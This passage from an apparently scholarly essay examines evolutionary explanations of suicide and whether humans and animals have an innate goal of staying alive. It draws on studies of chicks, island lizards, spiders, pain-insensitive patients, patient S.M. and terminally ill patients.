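Soper's most controversial claim is that many common mental disorders belong to this last line. Swanepoel and Soper (2024), in *Mental disorders may prevent, not cause, suicide*, point out that depression is closely linked to suicidal thoughts but only weakly to the much rarer step of acting on them. The danger can also increase when a patient's symptoms begin to lift. They infer that the loss of energy and motivation in depression protects people who are already in danger. They explain addiction as a way of coping with pain that usually keeps a person alive, despite the new risks it brings. They still want doctors to treat mental illness, but to treat the underlying distress as well, and they recommend keeping dangerous things out of reach during a crisis to give it time to pass.

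Their observations about depression have a simpler explanation. Exhaustion makes every kind of action harder, so a depressed person may be less likely to act on suicidal thoughts, just as she is less likely to cook dinner or answer letters. Low energy can protect her even if it did not evolve for that purpose.

Swanepoel and Soper propose two tests of the idea that mental disorders are a response to suicidal thoughts. First, the thoughts should often come early in an illness, not only at its worst. Second, people with chronic physical pain should have more suicidal thoughts and more mental disorders of many kinds, because pain of any kind can become unbearable. The first test may not separate the theories well, because long-lasting distress could cause the thoughts and the illness independently, in either order.

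The psychiatrists Abed and St John-Smith (2024), in *Evolution and suicide*, think the second test is likely to count against the theory. They report that people with chronic pain have more anxiety and depression, but that pain clinics around the world have not noticed an increase in psychotic illness. The increase in anxiety doesn't support Soper's theory, because he doesn't count anxiety among the defences. He considers it a much older response that humans share with many species.

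Their criticism is credible because they accept so much of the theory. They call it the most persuasive evolutionary account of suicide and agree that selection probably produced defences of some kind. They also provide further evidence that suicide is absent among people with severe intellectual disabilities. They object only to the claim that most common mental disorders are among the defences.

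Abed and St John-Smith also object that if severe disorders prevent suicide, women should have more of them, since about 2.3 men die by suicide worldwide for every woman. Women do have more mild and moderate depression, but severe psychotic disorders are either equally common in both sexes or more common in men, and men make up between 56 and 69 percent of psychiatric inpatients. Swanepoel and Soper attribute women's lower suicide rate to their attempts being less often fatal. Abed and St John-Smith reply that women's suicide deaths stay low even in the late teens and early twenties, when self-harm among women peaks.

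They find mild depression especially hard to reconcile with Soper's account, in which a cheerful mood is the first protection and depression replaces it with numbness and exhaustion. In severe depression, the exhaustion might make up for the lost cheerfulness. In mild depression, people lose the cheerfulness but keep most of their energy and ability to plan, which ought to leave them less safe than before.

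Swanepoel and Soper accept that age, sex and personality affect which defences a person develops. They could also say that men have more severe illness because more of them are in danger and need the defence. But this answer would make the theory very hard to test, because low suicide rates among people with a disorder could be taken as evidence that the defence was working, and high rates as evidence that the danger was great. To settle the matter, researchers would need to compare people in equal distress and see whether those who developed a disorder were less likely to die.

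Whether suicide can be predicted is also disputed. Soper, Malo Ocejo and Large (2022), in *On the Randomness of Suicide*, argue that suicides occur largely at random. On this view, the evolved defences already respond to every available warning sign, so the deaths that remain are those that no sign could have predicted. Swanepoel and Soper report that at least 95 percent of people whom doctors assess as high-risk do not take their own lives.

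Gaffney, Adams and colleagues (2023), replying to Soper and the psychologist Todd Shackelford, point out that any rare event is hard to predict in this sense. Suppose that one person in a thousand is in danger, and that a test correctly classifies 80 percent of the people in danger and 80 percent of everyone else. Among 100,000 people, it will flag 80 who are in danger and 19,980 who are not, so fewer than one warning in two hundred will be correct, even though the test is informative. We should therefore expect poor prediction with or without evolved defences.

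Gaffney and colleagues also defend a rival theory that depression and most suicidal behaviour evolved as believable signals of need from people whom others might not otherwise help. In their experiment, participants read about fictional victims of abuse and were more inclined to believe and help those who had become depressed or suicidal. The researchers acknowledge that people may react differently to real victims, and that they haven't shown that the benefits of such signals outweighed the dangers during human evolution. They also cite a review of 36 studies in which 44.5 percent of people who died by suicide had told someone of their intention. If they are right, suicidal behaviour usually serves to obtain a better life, and not every case is evidence of a wish to be dead.

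### Whether such defences amount to wanting to live

An installed goal is something a person wants, so a defence that only stops her from acting doesn't qualify, just as a locked door can keep her in a room without making her want to be there. Exhaustion makes any planned action harder, including seeing a doctor about a lump, so it would be a strange way to give someone the goal of staying alive. It also can't explain why the woman refuses the stranger, because accepting would take no planning and hardly any energy.

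The taboo makes people averse to suicide but not to death in general. Someone could believe that suicide is gravely wrong and still not mind dying of natural causes.

A resting mood above neutral resembles the extra 2 at every step of life in the arithmetic, which turned −10 into +10. Selection could have raised the value of every waking moment without changing an animal's choice between two berry bushes, because the extra amount would be the same at both. Only choices that involved a risk of death would change. Nobody has shown that mood works by simple addition, and people's moods are far from constant. But if this is roughly right, evolution could have made people want to live by making life pleasant. Survival still would not be a terminal goal, because the wish to live would fade if the pleasantness went and nothing else replaced it.

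Fear of death comes closest to an installed goal. In a note to *Brain-Type Fenders*, Soper accepts that this fear may cause problems but expects its protective effect to outweigh them. If humans reliably develop an aversion to being dead because those who had it left more descendants, then avoiding death is an installed goal, whatever Soper thinks about survival instincts. Unlike the drive the Stoics had in mind, it would belong only to humans and would appear only once a child understood what death is. But the fear could protect people without having evolved to do so, for example if each child learned it from frightened parents.

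Chatterjee and Rai (2021), in *Choosing Death Over Survival*, complain that evolutionary theories of suicide, including Soper's, have focused on why a trait would have evolved and explained too little about how it works. The complaint matters here because a goal and a barrier differ in how they work. Soper also needs to explain why selection would have relied on taboos, numbness and illness when a simple wish to live would have prevented suicide with much less harm. He could answer that selection could not easily have produced such a wish, because a wish to avoid death has to refer to something no living brain has experienced.

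## What animals avoid when they avoid death

Most animals probably don't know that they will die, yet they run, hide or fight when something threatens to kill them. Schopenhauer concluded that they fear death without knowing about it. But a mouse that runs from an owl could be avoiding the owl, the spreading shadow, its own fright, pain or death. Experimenters can separate some of these, for example by showing the mouse a shadow without an owl.

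### Chicks that flee a dark disk

Seneca believed that hens run from hawks and ignore geese without having learned the difference. In the 1930s the biologists Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen moved cardboard silhouettes over young birds and reported that short-necked shapes, like a hawk's, frightened them more than long-necked shapes, like a goose's. *Inexperienced preys know when to flee or to freeze* (Hébert, Versace and Vallortigara, 2019) reports that later work contradicted this finding several times, and that Tinbergen came to think the difference depended on experience. Young birds may simply get used to the shapes they see most often.

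Hébert and her co-authors hatched chicks in darkness and housed each one alone, with an object hanging at eye level and nothing moving overhead, to rule out experience. On its fourth day, each chick walked into an arena with a screen for a ceiling. Some chicks saw a black disk expand from 1 to 45 degrees of their field of view in one second, as an attacking bird would, while others saw a small disk glide across the screen in three and a half seconds, like a hawk passing at a distance. The 31 chicks that saw the expanding disk sped up, and the 33 that saw the gliding disk slowed down, which makes a small animal harder to spot.

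The chicks might have run from anything large or sudden, so the researchers tried two more displays. In one, the chicks showed no clear change of speed as the disk shrank from 45 degrees to 1. In the other, a disk of constant size darkened until the screen was as dim as it had been under the expanding disk, and the chicks slowed down sharply. The chicks had run because the disk expanded rapidly, not because it was large or dark.

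This is strong evidence against the claim that animals avoid danger only because similar things have hurt them before. Nothing overhead had ever hurt these chicks, and they had never seen another chick react with fear. From the start, they apparently treated an expanding disk as something to escape, unlike the child who had to burn herself before she avoided the glowing stove.

The experiment doesn't refute the distress theory as a whole. Evolution may have made expanding shapes frightening, so that a chick runs to end its fright. Or the disk may trigger the running directly, whether or not the chick is frightened. Hébert and colleagues measured how fast the chicks moved, and we can't tell from speed whether fright caused the running.

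Mice respond to expanding disks too, but the position of the disk matters. *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse* reports that mice ran to a shelter in 42 of 56 trials (75 percent) when the disk appeared overhead. When it appeared on a screen beside them, they ran in 36 of 68 trials (53 percent) and typically took 1.8 seconds to start, compared with less than half a second for the overhead disk. A weasel can kill a mouse as surely as an owl can, but the difference makes sense if natural selection fitted the response to birds of prey. Running may also be less useful against an attack along the ground.

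Inborn defensive reactions can vary. *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice* treats these reactions as genetically encoded but notes that they differ between wild and laboratory mice, and between mice from different laboratories.

### Tame animals on islands

Charles Darwin found two kinds of birds at Saint Paul's Rocks, off the coast of Brazil, that were so tame he thought he could have killed any number of them with his geological hammer (Scientific American, *Docile Island Animals Face Invader Threat*). He suspected that animals on remote islands lose their wariness because few predators live there.

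Cooper, Pyron and Garland (2014), in *Island tameness*, tested this idea with published data on 66 species of lizard. In each study, a researcher had walked towards a lizard at a steady pace and recorded how close he got before it ran. Island species let people come closer than mainland species did, and the farther an island was from the mainland, the closer its lizards let people come. This was still true after they allowed for body size and approach speed. They admit to having no direct evidence that a lack of predators is the cause.

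But that explanation makes sense, because a lizard that bolts from every harmless visitor loses time it could spend feeding or finding a mate. Bolder lizards should therefore leave more offspring where predators are rare. The change can be quick. Cooper and colleagues cite a lizard population that became tamer within 30 years of its introduction to an island with fewer predators.

Tameness becomes disastrous when people bring in new predators. According to *What Need for Speed?*, a paper on how fast island lizards sprint, feral cats alone have caused at least 48 extinctions of island species. But not all island animals are tame. *High Antipredatory Efficiency of Insular Lizards* reports that 58 percent of the lizards researchers chased on seven islands escaped, compared with 14 percent on the nearby mainland. Excessive specimen collecting by scientists on the islands may explain the difference,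 the paper suggests.

A bird that sits still while a cat approaches may still have a general aim of staying alive. Even a bird that badly wanted to live would sit still if it did not know that cats kill birds. Island tameness shows that the bird lacks a fear of cats or the knowledge that they are dangerous, but it does not show whether the bird wants to live.

Kirkpatrick and Navarrete argue that a general survival instinct would be useless, and their argument is stronger for other animals than for people. If an animal can't work out what threatens its life, selection should favour fears of particular cues. Such fears would produce island tameness when an unfamiliar predator arrives.

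### What an animal can know about death

The philosopher Susana Monsó thinks some animals understand death, at least in a limited way. In *How to Tell If Animals Can Understand Death*, she proposes that an animal has a minimal concept of death if it can classify some dead individuals as dead with some reliability. It must expect them to do what living beings of their kind normally do, and recognise that they don't do these things and can't start again.

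An animal could learn about death by observation. According to *Death is common, so is understanding it*, the animal comes to expect certain behaviour from living companions, notices when one stops behaving that way, and learns from repeated encounters that the change is permanent.

An animal can react to a corpse without understanding death. Ants carry dead nestmates to a refuse pile, but in 1958 the biologist E. O. Wilson and colleagues showed that they do the same to a live, struggling ant daubed with a chemical that corpses give off. *Mortality Awareness* contrasts such stereotyped reactions with cognitive ones, which an animal has to learn, which vary between individuals and which don't depend on one particular smell or sight.

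Monsó also draws on animals that play dead. A threatened opossum falls limp, drools, lets its tongue hang out and gives off a foul smell. She argues that selection could have produced such an elaborate display only if the opossum's predators had some concept of death. The opossum itself needn't understand anything. A sceptic could reply that a predator might leave the opossum alone because still, smelly meat has made it ill before.

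The evidence from primates consists mostly of observations of mothers. Elisa Fernández-Fueyo and colleagues (2021) collected 409 reports of how mothers in 50 primate species responded to the death of an infant. In about 80 percent of the species, some mothers carried the body, occasionally for weeks. Mothers were less likely to carry an infant after a violent death than after an illness. A mother may carry her dead infant because she hasn't understood that it is dead, or because she understands and finds it hard to let go, as a grieving human parent might.

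Karen McComb, Lucy Baker and Cynthia Moss (2006) presented objects to wild African elephants and found that the elephants took more interest in elephant skulls and ivory than in the skulls of other large animals. When offered the skulls of three dead matriarchs, the elephants showed no preference for the one that had led their own family. They were evidently interested in elephant remains, but they could have that interest without connecting a skull with an individual who used to be alive.

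In 2024 Parveen Kaswan and Akashdeep Roy described five dead Asian elephant calves found in ditches on tea estates in northern Bengal, covered with earth and with their legs pointing upwards. They interpreted these as burials. But the calves could also have slipped into the ditches while their herds were dragging them, and the elephants could have pushed earth onto the bodies while trying to reach them.

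Kaeli Swift and John Marzluff (2015) tested what American crows learn from a dead crow. They put out food for wild crows and then sent a person in a mask to stand nearby holding a dead crow. The crows gathered, scolded the masked person and became slower to return to the food. Some still scolded the same mask six weeks later, when the person wearing it held nothing. To the crows, the body could simply be a sign of danger, like an alarm call.

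Stories about animals and their dead are also selective, because people tend to film the elephant that lingers over a body and not the one that walks past. Ristau, a scientist who studies animal minds, thinks much of the behaviour others describe as death rituals has simpler explanations.

An animal that met Monsó's definition might still not fear its own death. Her minimal concept leaves out personal mortality (the knowledge that one will die too), which is a separate component in the fuller list she starts from. A chimpanzee could know that her infant will never move again without having thought that the same will happen to her.

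### When breeding costs an animal its life

Pacific salmon stop eating when they enter fresh water, use up their bodies on the journey upstream, and die within weeks of spawning. O. H. Robertson reported in 1961 that some kokanee salmon he castrated before they matured lived to be eight, about twice the usual age. Salmon therefore die because of the bodily changes that prepare them to breed. Biologists explain this by life history, the way selection divides an animal's limited energy between growing, surviving and reproducing over its lifetime. The journey is so hard that few salmon would survive to make it again, so those that put all their energy into breeding once leave more offspring.

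Male redback spiders take a more active part in their own deaths. While mating, the male twists his abdomen onto the female's fangs, and she eats him in 65 percent of matings (Andrade, 2003, *Risky mate search and male self-sacrifice in redback spiders*). Andrade had earlier found that males that were eaten mated for longer and fertilised more eggs than males that survived, and that their partners were more likely to reject the next suitor (1996, *Sexual selection for male sacrifice in the Australian redback spider*). Together these benefits roughly double a male's paternity, according to Andrade's university, the University of Toronto Scarborough.

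Whether being eaten increases a male redback's paternity depends on his chance of mating again. Suppose he gains 1 unit of paternity if he survives mating and 2 if the female eats him. A survivor can still let a second female eat him if he finds one. If his chance of finding her is p, his expected paternity from surviving is 1 + 2p, which is more than 2 only if p is above one half. University of Toronto Scarborough's *Why sexual suicide benefits male spiders* reports that only 20 percent of male redbacks ever mate. If a survivor's chance of finding another female is also 0.2, his expected paternity is 1.4, so males that sacrifice themselves leave more offspring on average.

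In other spiders, the male loses even less by being eaten. *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals*, a review of why some animals breed once and die, cites a comparison of 157 spider genera and species, which found that sexual cannibalism tended to occur in those where mating damages the male's genitals too badly for him to mate again.

A redback male doesn't offer himself every time he mates. Males also mate with females that are one moult short of adulthood, and according to *Alternative mating tactics in brown widow spiders*, they don't somersault with these females. The male need not weigh his life against his offspring to behave this way, since a rule as simple as "somersault if she is adult" would be enough.

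Honeybees need a different explanation, because a worker hardly ever has offspring of her own. When she stings a mammal, her barbed sting lodges in its skin and tears out of her body, and she dies. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 how selection can favour such an act through its benefits to relatives. A gene for helping can spread if

r × b > c,

where b is the number of extra offspring the relative has, c is the number the helper gives up, and r is their relatedness, roughly the chance that they share a given gene through common descent. If a queen has mated equally with ten males, a worker's average relatedness to the new queens her mother produces is 0.3. Suppose the worker's attack saves enough of the colony for it to produce one more queen. The left side is then 0.3, while c is close to 0, so the sting pays.

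These cases fit Buss's point that selection works through reproduction, but they are weak evidence of what an animal wants, because the bee almost certainly doesn't know that stinging will kill her. A soldier who knowingly gives his life for his comrades has ranked something above his own survival, whereas the bee may only be attacking an intruder.

### The dispute over animal suicide

If an animal killed itself to escape suffering, we would learn that it understood something about death and that distress could outweigh any wish it had to live. Peña-Guzmán (2017), in *Can nonhuman animals commit suicide?*, argues against the common view that only humans have the abilities suicide requires. He points out that animals suffer from negative emotions and mental disorders, and he holds that self-destructive behaviour varies along a continuum in humans and other species. He also argues that researchers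 who use animals to study human suicide must assume that animals resemble humans closely enough for the results to apply to humans.

The psychiatrist Antonio Preti accepts much of this continuity but denies that it shows animals commit suicide. In *Animal suicide* (2018), he reports that studies of thousands of species have found nothing in the wild comparable to human suicide. Lemmings die while moving to new territory, and rodents infected with a certain parasite approach cats because the infection has changed their behaviour. A captive deer may injure itself while looking for a way out. Preti argues that suicide requires an intention to die, or at least the expectation of dying, and he dismisses the well-known stories about dolphins and whales as fables.

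Hediger (2018), in *Animal suicide and “anthropodenial”*, thinks some animals may take their own lives, given what scientists have learned about animals' mental and social abilities. Hadley replies that an animal could be self-conscious and still be unable to intend its own death.

A continuum also groups together behaviours with very different causes. Mikhalevich (2018) compares humans who die attacking an enemy with carpenter ants that do the same. The humans are motivated by culture and belief, while the ants respond to chemical signals. Placing both on one scale of self-destruction doesn't show what either was trying to achieve.

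Another objection, from Soper and Shackelford, is that Peña-Guzmán needs to explain what stops the vast majority of animals from killing themselves. They think natural selection would not have preserved a capacity for suicide without defences against it.

This demand is fair, but he has ways to meet it. The understanding involved might be so rare among animals that it never threatened enough of them for selection to act on. Animals might also have a strong inborn wish to live, though Soper would not want to concede this. Or their lives might contain enough that they enjoy.

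The simplest explanation for why animals don't kill themselves is that they lack the idea that death would end their distress. Monsó's minimal concept of death doesn't include this idea. An elephant could know that a dead companion will never get up again without ever thinking of death as a way out of pain. So even if many species understand death in her sense, the absence of suicide among them wouldn't show that they want to live.

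### Fright, reflex or a wish to live

The chicks show that an animal can avoid things that could kill it without painful experience or a concept of death. Telling an inborn fear from an inborn reflex is much harder. If mice given a drug that made them perfectly calm still ran from the expanding disk, their running would not depend on fright, and the distress theory would be wrong about that response. If they stopped running, the result would be less clear, because drugs that calm an animal often also make it sluggish.

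Evidence from animals also can't settle whether people have a goal of staying alive. Only a creature that can represent death in some way can have a goal that refers to it, so humans could have evolved such a goal later, on top of older fears, even if mice lack it completely. Chicks manage without such a goal, but this doesn't show that people do, because chicks live among dangers their ancestors faced for millions of years, while people also have to make decisions such as whether to have an operation.

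## Evidence from people who feel little pain or fear, and from what people fear in death

People, unlike mice, can say how they feel about dying, and a few lack one of the feelings that might explain why humans avoid death. Some have never felt pain, one woman hardly ever feels pain or anxiety, and another was not afraid when someone threatened her with a knife. These cases allow a rough version of the removal test. If people avoid death only to escape distress, those who feel much less distress should do much less to stay alive.

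### People who have never felt pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare genetic condition, are born unable to feel pain, though many feel touch and warmth normally. By studying six children from northern Pakistan, Cox, Reimann and colleagues traced one form of the condition to a gene that pain-sensing nerves need (*An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain*, 2006). By the age of four, all six had bitten and injured their lips or tongue, according to Science News' *Hurt Blocker*. Their fractures went unnoticed until a child limped or stopped using an arm.

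A boy who felt no pain walked on hot coals for an audience at age ten. He died on his fourteenth birthday after jumping off the roof of a house, HealthDay's *Rare gene mutation removes all ability to feel pain* reports. He may have wanted to live and misjudged the roof. He also used to entertain people by leaping out of trees, according to Scientific American's *MIND on Pain*, and those leaps had never hurt him. If applause is worth +2 to him and his learning rate is 0.5, the learning formula raises the value of leaping from 0 to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and no pain ever lowers it. His death is therefore weak evidence that a child who feels no pain doesn't care whether he lives.

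Nobody knows how much congenital insensitivity to pain shortens lives. In older figures for a form that also prevents sweating, nearly 20 percent of children died before the age of three, though *Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis* (2026) reports that outcomes have improved considerably. These children can die from overheating, so the figure doesn't measure carelessness. Evidence about adults comes from scattered cases. *Mutant SCN9A Susceptible to Charcot Neuroarthropathy in a Patient With Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes a man of 42 whose older brother, with similar symptoms, had died in an accident the year before, though people who feel pain die in accidents too.

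*Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity to pain* (Zhang, Sharif and colleagues, 2016) describes five adults aged 23 to 57 with another form of the condition. Three had bitten off the tip of their tongue as children. All five had lost the ends of fingers or toes to infections that began with minor injuries, and one had lost a leg below the knee. They were of normal intelligence and felt the full range of emotions, including painful ones, so they could still feel grief and anxiety despite lacking bodily pain.

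People born unable to feel pain learn substitutes for it. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain*, a report on newly found mutations, describes a British girl who used to injure her fingers by biting them. She had stopped by the age of five because adults had taught her and reasoned with her, and because the sight of blood upset her. In MEL Magazine, a man named Steven recalls that his parents trained him and his brother to say "ouch" whenever they hit something, as a reminder to check for damage, and he still does so. By contrast, Brand's leprosy patients ignored the painless alarms he gave them, perhaps because the alarms were unreliable and the patients first received them as adults.

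These cases refute the idea that people need pain to keep themselves alive, but the injuries show that other ways of avoiding harm are poor substitutes for it. The cases don't refute the wider distress theory, because a child can learn to fear blood from her parents' alarm without ever feeling a cut. They also don't establish a basic wish to survive. Steven checks his leg after a knock, but he would have good reason to check it even if he cared only about being able to walk.

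### A woman with hardly any pain or anxiety

Jo Cameron lacks anxiety as well as pain. Doctors noticed her at 66, when she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a hand operation that is normally very painful. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) reports two genetic changes that together seem to slow the breakdown of anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Her blood contained about 70 percent more anandamide than the blood of four comparison subjects.

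She often burned herself and noticed only when she smelled her burning flesh. At 70 she scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and she said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. According to BBC Science Focus' *A genetic mutation could help us understand how to stop pain*, when her car overturned in a ditch, she climbed out and went to help the other driver, ignoring her cuts and bruises. "My brain doesn't stop me from doing things, which is stupid really," she said.

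She reached her seventies fit and active, which is some evidence that more than distress keeps people alive, though not strong evidence, since she may have faced few dangers that caution would have helped her avoid. She also had a hip replaced and a thumb rebuilt, although neither joint hurt. She presumably had the thumb rebuilt because it was becoming hard to use. Her operations suggest that people will have surgery for reasons other than relief from pain or worry, but neither operation was meant to save her life.

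She also still feels some kinds of distress. One dose of morphine made her severely sick for two days, and a score of zero on a short questionnaire doesn't mean she has never worried.

Habib and colleagues were interested in new treatments for pain, and they do not report asking her whether or why she wants to go on living. If she refused the stranger's offer of a painless death, dread would be an unlikely reason. But Habib and colleagues describe her as happy and optimistic, and she has a husband and two children, so she could refuse because she enjoys her life or because of her family. Her refusal would count against the distress theory without showing that survival is a basic goal.

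### A woman who is not afraid of snakes or knives

A patient known as S.M. feels little fear, though her sense of pain is less affected. A rare genetic disease destroyed her amygdala, a structure on each side of the brain that helps people respond to threats. Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues tried to frighten her when she was 44, as they report in *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (2011).

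She had said for years that she hated snakes and tried to avoid them. But in a pet shop she held one for more than three minutes and asked 15 times whether she could touch a larger one, although the shop assistant kept warning her that the larger snakes could bite. In a haunted house she led a group of strangers through the dark corridors, laughed at the monsters and poked one in the head out of curiosity. Frightening films entertained her, while other films made her laugh or shout with disgust. She also scored near the bottom on all eight questionnaires she completed about fear, including fear of dying.

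Attackers had also threatened her with a knife and with a gun, and an act of domestic violence had almost killed her. She remembered feeling upset and angry, but not afraid. Anyone living in her poor, high-crime area might have had such experiences, but the researchers thought her difficulty noticing threats and learning to avoid them had probably put her in danger more often.

This is evidence that fear plays a large part in keeping people alive. S.M. had normal intelligence and knew that some snakes were dangerous, but this didn't stop her from reaching for them. If she had a general goal of staying alive, it was too weak to overcome her curiosity. But she may have thought the risk was small because a shop assistant was standing beside her, and people with a normal fear of death also do dangerous things for fun. Her low scores on fear of dying don't settle whether she had such a goal, because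 a person who doesn't fear death may still love life, a distinction Ngo makes.

There is some dispute about why she lacks fear. *Patient SM*, from How Emotions Are Made, points out that her brain is also abnormal in areas closely connected to the amygdala. In the Martinos Center's *It's All in the Eyes*, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that people don't need an amygdala to feel fear. She thinks the amygdala helps them attend to important things, such as the whites of another person's widened eyes. The removal test relies on S.M. having shown so little fear, whichever part of her brain was responsible.

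### Panic without an amygdala

S.M. could still feel terror. Feinstein, Buzza and colleagues (2013), in *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage*, asked her and identical twin sisters with similar damage to take a breath of air containing 35 percent carbon dioxide. Jarrett (2013), in *Extreme fear experienced without the amygdala*, reports that within seconds S.M. was groping at the mask and crying for help. After the researchers took it off, her body went rigid, and about half a minute passed before she began to calm down and let go of the experimenter's hand. She called it the worst feeling she had ever had.

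The twins panicked as well, and all three women said the feeling was completely new to them. They panicked again when the researchers repeated the test, but ordinary air didn't bother them. Only three of the twelve people with undamaged brains panicked. If brain damage made no difference, the chance that all three patients would be among the six of fifteen participants who panicked is (6 × 5 × 4) / (15 × 14 × 13), or about 4 percent. That is suggestive, but the twins share their genes as well as their disease, so they aren't really two separate cases.

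The researchers think that snakes and scary films frighten people through the eyes and ears, via the amygdala, whereas carbon dioxide acts on receptors inside the body that send signals directly to the brainstem and other areas. The patients didn't become anxious before the test, although many healthy participants began to sweat or had a faster heartbeat (University of Iowa, *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats*, 2013). The amygdala may prepare people for danger and restrain panic once it starts, which would explain why all three patients panicked.

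Their panic also fits an older idea from the psychiatrist Donald Klein (not the psychoanalyst Melanie Klein), who proposed that humans have an evolved suffocation monitor that sounds an alarm when carbon dioxide builds up. *Chronic immobilization stress occludes in vivo cortical activation in an animal model* reports that people with panic disorder react even to small doses of the gas. Klein thought their monitors were too sensitive.

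S.M.'s reactions are hard to explain by a single drive that responds to threats to her life. She was not afraid of the knife, which could easily have killed her, but she was terrified after one breath of gas in a laboratory with doctors present, when she was very unlikely to die. Her panic followed a bodily sign of suffocation rather than her judgement of the risk. We should expect this if separate fear responses evolved for separate dangers.

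A distress theorist can also accept the result, because the alarm is extremely unpleasant and S.M. tried to pull off the mask to end it. Gerald Wiest and colleagues reported in 2006 that another patient with the same disease had developed repeated panic attacks, with a pounding heart, breathlessness and a fear of dying. If struggling for breath makes people think they are dying, the experience could be another way they come to dread death. This would explain the dread only in people who have choked, nearly drowned or panicked, unless others can learn it by watching or listening to them.

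### Fear of dying and fear of being dead

In 1969 Lora-Jean Collett and David Lester published a questionnaire with separate questions about dying and about being dead. In a later version, people rate how much it disturbs them that they will miss so much after they die and, separately, how much the pain of dying disturbs them. People who worry about one tend to worry about the other, but not always equally. A woman who dreads a painful final month and doesn't mind being dead could get the same total score as a man who feels the opposite, so a single score for "death anxiety" can hide whether someone fears a painful death or being dead.

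The distress theory easily explains her answers. His are harder to explain, because being dead doesn't hurt. Cochrane, in *Fear of Death and the Will to Live*, describes how one fear can lead to the other. You walk past a graveyard in winter, wonder how cold the ground is and imagine lying in it. At first this is like imagining walking barefoot in the snow. Then you remember that you wouldn't be there to feel the cold, which is worse. Cochrane suggests that when people face a danger, they estimate whether they could cope with it. On this account, they panic about death because they conclude that they couldn't cope with it at all, since they would no longer exist.

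If Cochrane is right, some people fear death for a reason unrelated to expecting to suffer. But he accepts that nobody can coherently imagine their own absence, and Lucretius would say that the frightened person is still secretly picturing someone in the ground. Cochrane relies largely on his own experience and that of other writers, and philosophers who publish on death may be unusually prone to these thoughts. Questionnaires can show that people dread being dead, but not whether they would still dread it if they had never associated death with pain or grief.

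People also seem to expect dying to be worse than it is. In 2017, Amelia Goranson and colleagues compared the blogs of people with terminal cancer or a fatal nerve disease with posts by volunteers who imagined having only months to live. The dying patients used more positive words and fewer negative ones, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *We fear death, but what if dying isn't as bad as we think?* Dying people who keep a public blog may be more cheerful than most. Still, if healthy people overestimate the misery of dying, correcting the mistake ought to reduce their fear of dying, though it would give them no reason to mind being dead any less.

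Psychologists who study suicide distinguish fearlessness about death from the ability to bear pain. Thomas Joiner's theory treats both as part of the capability to act on a wish to die. In 2014 Jessica Ribeiro and colleagues tested a revised version of the standard questionnaire, whose seven questions measure only fearlessness about death, so researchers have to measure pain tolerance separately. This distinction is weak evidence against a distress theory. If fear of death were only fear of pain, we might expect fearlessness about death and pain tolerance to be nearly the same, but someone can tolerate a great deal of pain and still hate it. The distinction is even weaker evidence against a theory in which the dread comes from grief.

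People who can't feel physical pain may still want to hurt themselves. In *When Pain Cannot Protect*, Rangith (2026) describes a woman in her early twenties with congenital insensitivity to pain who was admitted to a psychiatric ward after repeated self-harm. Rangith argues that she lacked a basic deterrent to injury. Soper counts emotional suffering as pain, so her case is compatible with his theory. It also shows that the absence of bodily pain is an incomplete test of what happens when pain is removed. But one psychiatric patient can't show how most people with the condition feel about their lives.

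### Children who understand death, and monks who deny the self

Virginia Slaughter and Maya Griffiths (2007) found that children with a more mature understanding of death were less afraid of it, after allowing for age and general anxiety. They interviewed 90 children aged four to eight about what death is and how much it frightened them, and asked parents how anxious the children were in general. If people dread death as soon as they understand it, the children with a more mature understanding should have been more afraid.

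A young child may think that dead people are cold, lonely or shut in a box, and she has less to fear once she learns that they feel nothing. This supports the view that small children who fear death mostly fear suffering, and it counts against Cannell's claim that children are terrified as soon as they grasp the concept. But the study measured each child only once, and calm parents may both explain death better and frighten their children less. Like Tolstoy's Ivan Ilyich, the children with a mature concept may also understand that everyone dies without yet being fully convinced that they will.

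Children can be hard to console. When Cochrane's daughter was seven, her mother told her that people have children to replace themselves, and the girl became afraid of having children.

Many Buddhists hold that no lasting self exists, only a changing series of thoughts and sensations. On this view, death doesn't destroy anything that would otherwise have lasted, so people who hold it might be expected to fear death less. Shaun Nichols and colleagues tested this in *Death and the Self* (2018) by comparing Tibetan monks with lay Tibetans, lay Bhutanese, Indian Hindus and Americans. The monks denied most firmly that the self continues, but they were also the most afraid of death.

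The researchers then asked people whether they would give up a slightly longer life so that someone else could live longer. The monks were the least willing. This answer is more informative than a fear score because it is about what the monks would choose, not only how they feel.

The result counts against Epicurus's view that the right beliefs would remove the fear. It fits a basic drive that philosophy can't change, but it also fits a learned fear that persists after the reasons for it are gone. Most monks believe in rebirth, so they may fear suffering in a bad next life and want more time to prepare for it. Monks also think about death a great deal, and perhaps some became monks because it already frightened them. Nichols and colleagues compared existing groups, so they can't tell whether the teaching made anyone more or less afraid.

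### How the will to live changes during terminal illness

Healthy people rarely have to choose between continued life and relief from distress, but people who are dying may have to. Harvey Chochinov and colleagues (1999) asked 168 cancer patients in palliative care to rate their will to live twice a day on a scale from 0 to 100. A typical patient's rating changed by less than 10 points between one time and another, but on average a patient's biggest swing was about 33 points within 12 hours and 68 points within 30 days.

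The four best predictors of a patient's rating were depression, anxiety, shortness of breath and general sense of wellbeing, and their importance changed as the illness progressed. Pain was not among the four, though most of these patients were presumably receiving good pain relief. The role of breathlessness recalls S.M.'s strong reaction to carbon dioxide, when she wanted the mask off so that she could breathe. A patient who has been short of breath for weeks and expects no improvement has no similar way to get quick relief.

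A will to live that can drop by a third of the scale in an afternoon could still be a basic goal, since the strength of any motive can vary, as hunger does. The phrase "will to live" is also ambiguous. A patient who is gasping for air may still want to live but give a low rating because she wants the gasping to stop even more. The ratings may therefore reflect which motive is stronger at the time. They also can't show whether depression came first, since losing the will to live could itself make someone depressed.

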